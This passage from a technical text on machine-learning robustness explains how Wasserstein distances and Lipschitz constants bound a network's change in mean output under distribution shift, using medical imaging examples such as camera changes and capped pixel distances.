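A few broken inputs can dominate an order-1 radius. If one image in a thousand arrives as a black frame at a Euclidean distance of 30 from the original, it contributes 0.03 to the radius, six times the 0.005 of the running example. For outputs between 0 and 1, this is needlessly pessimistic, since no single input can change the output by more than 1. The remedy is to cap the ground distance at 1/L. The network keeps its constant L, because

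$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\min\big(1,\,L\,d(x,y)\big)=L\,\min\big(1/L,\,d(x,y)\big).$$

With L = 1, the black frames now contribute 0.001.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's meaning changes. In a grey image of 1,000 × 1,000 values between 0 and 1, brightening a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by 0.1, enough to suggest a small lesion, moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1. Raising the whole image by one brightness step (1/255), which no doctor would notice, moves it by 3.9. A ball wide enough for the second change also lets a lesion appear in every image. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can move it even further. If the image has vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift reverses every value, which gives the largest possible distance.

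Weighting the variables by how much the network responds to them can tighten the bound. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01x₂ and the shift raises x₂ by 1. With the Euclidean distance, the radius is 1 and L is about 1, so the bound is also about 1. With the ground distance |x₁ − y₁| + 0.01|x₂ − y₂|, the radius is 0.01 and L is 1, so the bound is 0.01, which equals the true change in the expected output.

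For data that mix numbers with categories, such as patient records, Le and Malick suggest a distance that adds a norm for the numbers to a count of the categories that differ, with a separate penalty κ for a changed label. The distance added by a changed category must depend on the network. If switching a patient's admission type can change the predicted risk by 0.3, the switch must add at least 0.3 to the distance for L to be 1. A shift that changes only the admission type, for 5% of patients, then uses at least 0.015 of the radius.

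Distances between learned features go further. If the network first computes k features φ(x) and then an output h(φ(x)), where h has constant L_h, the ordinary bound applies to the features:

$$\big|\mathbb E_Q[f]-\mathbb E_P[f]\big|\le L_h\,W_1\big(\varphi(P),\varphi(Q)\big).$$

The empirical distribution now converges to the population distribution at a rate that depends on k rather than on the number of pixels. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same improvement for linear models, where the rate is 1/√N for a single direction and N^(−1/k) for k directions when k > 2.

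The features must come from the network itself or contain everything it uses. If a separate model supplies them, two images with identical features may receive different outputs, in which case no finite L exists. Measuring distance in features also moves some of the network's sensitivity from L into ρ. An attack that barely changes the pixels may change the features a lot, so a radius that easily covers a change of camera may not cover the attack.

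### Checking the bound against an observed change

Once inputs from Q arrive, we can estimate the new mean output by running the network on them, without a shift bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error. We can also use the inputs to test the assumed radius, although samples can refute a radius much more easily than they can confirm one.

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the change in the mean of any function with Lipschitz constant 1 is a lower bound on W₁. Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and outputs between 0 and 1 has a mean output of 0.50 on 10,000 old inputs and 0.56 on 10,000 new ones. Allowing for sampling error in both means, the true change, and therefore W₁, is at least 0.025 with 99% confidence. An assumed radius of 0.005 would then be too small by a factor of at least five. This test works in any number of dimensions because it compares only two averages.

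An upper bound on the radius needs a coupling, and paired measurements provide one. Suppose a clinic photographs 10,000 patients' skin with both its old camera and its new one. The distance between each patient's two photographs, capped at 1/L, lies between 0 and 1/L, and its average over the population is at least W₁ for the capped distance. If L = 1 and the average over these patients is 0.25, the radius is at most 0.265 with 99% confidence. The slow rate N^(−1/n) does not apply, because the pairing replaces the search for the coupling with the smallest average distance. If the network's mean output differs by 0.02 between the two sets of photographs, the bound on the change in mean output is about 13 times the observed change.

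Pairing measures the effect of the camera and leaves out any change in the patients. The two machines in the breast screening study imaged different women, so the difference between their recall rates reflected both causes.

Past shifts are often the only guide to a future one. If a hospital has measured 19 earlier shifts, and the next one arises in the same way as they did, the chance that it is larger than all of them is at most 1 in 20. The same reasoning works for past changes in the mean output, without L or ρ, but measured radii also apply to networks the hospital has not yet trained.
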